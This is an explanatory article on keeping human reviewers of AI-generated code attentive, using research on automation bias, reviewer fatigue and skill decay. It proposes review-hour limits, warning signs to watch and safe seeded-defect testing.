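Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made pilots accountable during simulated flights, but the pilots' performance did not change significantly. A later analysis of the same data found that pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more. Making pilots accountable may have had little effect because professional pilots already know their decisions matter. But the later analysis can't show that feeling accountable causes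 checking, since careful pilots are probably more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

Being accountable for AI output can also tire reviewers. In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), practitioners described checking and justifying AI output until they felt able to stand behind it, and some found the effort hard to sustain. One said that AI "hasn't eased my cognitive load" because they had to go through the results line by line.

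Each month, a manager could pick two of each reviewer's approved changes at random and ask how the reviewer checked them. Discussing each change might take 15 minutes. The questions should be about the checking, whether or not a fault turned up later, because a careful reviewer can miss a fault and a careless one can approve a change that happens to have none. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think harder when they know beforehand that they will have to explain their decision-making to someone whose opinion they can't guess, so the team should announce the practice in advance.

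Adding a second reviewer costs more, and a second crew member made no difference in Skitka's flight experiment. However, the second person in each of the 48 pairs also had 75 multiplication problems to do, and only the first could press the buttons. The experiment therefore tested a busy assistant with the same monitoring job, and many second reviewers are unfortunately in that position.

People may also make less effort when someone else shares the task. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which members of three-person groups made more than twice as many errors in detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. A team can reduce this effect by giving two reviewers different jobs. For the refund change, one could read the code that saves refunds while the other writes awkward test cases from the balance rule without seeing the code. Neither would see the other's findings until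 both had finished. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement with AI-written code, so it makes sense only for changes where a missed fault would be very expensive.

### Fatigue and review hours

AI can make each task easier and still leave people more tired. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 60 people do three Python tasks under four conditions: suggestions inside the editor, a chat window, a structured way of writing prompts, and no AI. The three AI conditions used the same model. People with AI worked faster, wrote more correct code and reported a lower workload. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and the work of checking the AI's output partly explained the rise.

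Fan and colleagues measured that work with an index that combined failed runs, the time before the code first compiled, rewriting, pauses and switches between activities. The index is better than asking people how much they checked, but it may also reflect fatigue, because tired people pause more and make more mistakes. The experiment covered a single session, with a small follow-up the next day, so it doesn't show how people feel after months of reviewing.

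Longer-term evidence is less clear. Mali and colleagues describe a two-round survey of developers. In both rounds, 84% said AI had improved their productivity. Among those who answered both times, the share who thought AI had worsened their mental load, feedback or ability to concentrate rose from 14% to 27%. But the average ratings for load and concentration didn't change significantly, and the average for feedback improved, so the rise may reflect a minority who were struggling.

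Working hours may also be getting longer. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports an analysis of more than 500 developers by Multitudes, a company that sells tools for tracking software teams. The developers merged 27.2% more pull requests but made 19.6% more commits outside their normal hours. The analysis doesn't establish that AI caused this, and the company's chief executive thought employers' higher expectations contributed.

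None of these studies gives a safe number of review hours. The programmer Steve Yegge recommends at most four or five hours a day with agents, according to O'Reilly's *Burnout and Cognitive Debt*, but this is advice from experience. Many countries limit airport screeners to about 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time. However, in a 2020 experiment, Daniela Buser and colleagues had screeners work for an hour and found little sign that detection got worse.

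A team therefore has to start with a guess and adjust it. One reasonable plan is two or three hours of close reading a day, in blocks of about an hour, starting with the riskiest change. If reviewers find noticeably fewer problems late in the day, the daily limit is too high. Managers shouldn't wait for complaints, because people don't always notice the strain. White and colleagues found this with students who used a chatbot.

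A limit on hours also limits how much the team can merge. If four developers each read closely for two and a half hours a day, they have 50 hours a week, enough for about 16 changes like the refund feature at three hours each. If the agents produce 30, the team has to let some wait or ask for fewer, since otherwise people will read nearly twice as fast.

A code reviewer moved from refunds to an unfamiliar service can no longer use the knowledge that made their reviews useful. Rotation doesn't have this drawback at an airport, where one queue of bags is much like another. It is better to keep reviewers on code they know and have them alternate review with writing code, fixing bugs or talking to customers. Two people who both know refunds could also swap the roles of main and backup reviewer every month or two. That keeps them both familiar with the code, though each swap requires a short handover.

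### Losing skills that nobody practises

A reviewer who stays alert can still lose skill. The most discussed recent evidence comes from Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied doctors at four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the centres began using AI that highlights possible growths, but doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%).

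The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The researchers suggest that doctors who got used to the AI became less attentive without it. But the study was observational and compared different patients at different times, so something other than the AI may have changed. Critics pointed out that the centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. In the second period, the rate was only about 25% even with the AI, which also suggests that something else had changed. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may have kept it but looked less carefully because they were used to help.

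In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse at these tasks.

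Manual skills can fade too. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots and found that those on long-haul routes, who make few landings, flew less precisely by hand than those on short-haul routes. Recent practice seemed to matter more than total experience, though the airline didn't assign pilots to routes at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

For programmers, losing the skills in Casner's second group is the greater concern. A reviewer has to follow a refund through several files, predict what happens next and notice when a passing test proves nothing. Forgetting loop syntax matters much less, because an agent can supply it. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". That is one person's impression, and no study seems to have followed working programmers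 for years after they stopped writing code.

Reviewers who read code closely every day still practise part of the skill of programming, whereas a pilot watching an autopilot may not be practising even part of theirs. Programmers therefore may not need to write everything by hand, and a few months with an agent may not ruin their skills. As a precaution, each reviewer could spend two hours of every 80-hour fortnight, only 2.5% of their time, finding a real bug or writing a small feature without AI. If reviewers who used to find such bugs in an hour begin to need three, the team should schedule more of this practice.

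### Four signs to watch

A manager can't see attention directly, but a code-hosting platform records several things that may change when it fades.

| Sign | Possible warning | Harmless explanation | How people could improve the number without reviewing better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent approvals | The share rises | The changes are simpler | Write "looks good" on everything |
| Minutes per changed line | The figure falls | More of the lines are renamed variables | Leave the page open during lunch |
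| Share of comments that lead to a change | The share falls | Reviewers ask more questions | Comment only on spelling and names |
| Catch rate for seeded defects | The rate falls | The latest defects were harder | Plant easy defects, or warn colleagues |

A reviewer who reads the 600 lines of the refund change in two hours spends 12 seconds per line, while one who approves them after ten minutes spends one second per line. A manager has reason to ask about the faster review, but should compare speeds only between similar changes, since one second per line is plenty for a mechanical edit.

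The share of comments that lead to a change is especially hard to interpret when an agent wrote the code. A human author might refuse a bad suggestion, but an agent will often carry it out. If a reviewer mistakenly asks the agent to remove a check against duplicate payments and it complies, that comment raises the share.

He and colleagues repeat the warning that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The company they studied targeted the number of merged pull requests, which measured the faster output but not the less thorough review. A team that rewarded reviewers for comments would probably get more comments. These signs work best as reasons to start a conversation, so they shouldn't affect anyone's pay. Watching all four also helps, because they are harder to fake together. If silent approvals fall but reviewers spend no more time per line and catch no more seeded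 defects, they are probably just writing "looks good" more often.

### What a catch rate of 12 out of 20 means

Seeded defects come closest to measuring what the team cares about, because somebody knows the right answer. Suppose the invoicing team plants 20 in a quarter and reviewers catch 12. The catch rate is

12 ÷ 20 = 60%.

With so few defects, this figure depends heavily on chance. The 95% interval runs from roughly 36% to 81%, so the result is reasonably compatible with any true catch rate in that range.

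If reviewers catch 12 of 20 seeded defects one quarter and 9 the next, the drop is weak evidence of complacency. Even if nothing had changed, two quarters would differ by three or more catches about four times in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 60% to 45%, the team would need about 170 seeded defects in each quarter. At half an hour per review, that is 85 hours of work a quarter, which a small team can't justify. Twenty defects are still enough to detect a collapse, such as a fall to 4 catches, which would be unlikely to result from bad luck.

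Adding up a year's results helps a little. If reviewers catch 48 of 80 defects, the interval narrows to roughly 48% to 71%. The calculation also assumes that the defects are equally hard to catch and that each catch is independent, and neither is quite true.

The figures are even less useful for judging individuals. If five equally good reviewers each get four of the 20 defects and catch 60% on average, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will catch one or none. A manager who warns that person is probably punishing bad luck. The team will learn more by asking, for each missed defect, whether the reviewer opened the right file, understood the rule and ran a test that could have failed.

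A seeded defect must never be merged into the shared code, because the team would then have harmed its own customers in order to test its reviewers. Relying on someone to remember which change contains the defect isn't safe enough. The team should take these precautions:

- Plant the defect in a copy of a change, on a branch from which nobody can release.
- Set the platform to block the merge however many people approve it.
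- Tell the reviewer about the defect as soon as they decide, then delete the copy.
- Review the real change separately, so that approval of the copy doesn't count.
- Have a second person confirm that the defect isn't in the shared code.

An attentive reviewer may recognise the unusual branch and guess that it is a test, which would inflate the measured catch rate. That is a much smaller problem than a planted fault in the payment system.

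Reviewers also need to know that the programme exists. In 2021, a senior Linux kernel maintainer banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there sent in deliberately faulty patches without telling the reviewers. A company can avoid this kind of anger by asking its reviewers to agree to the programme beforehand, without telling them which changes contain a defect.
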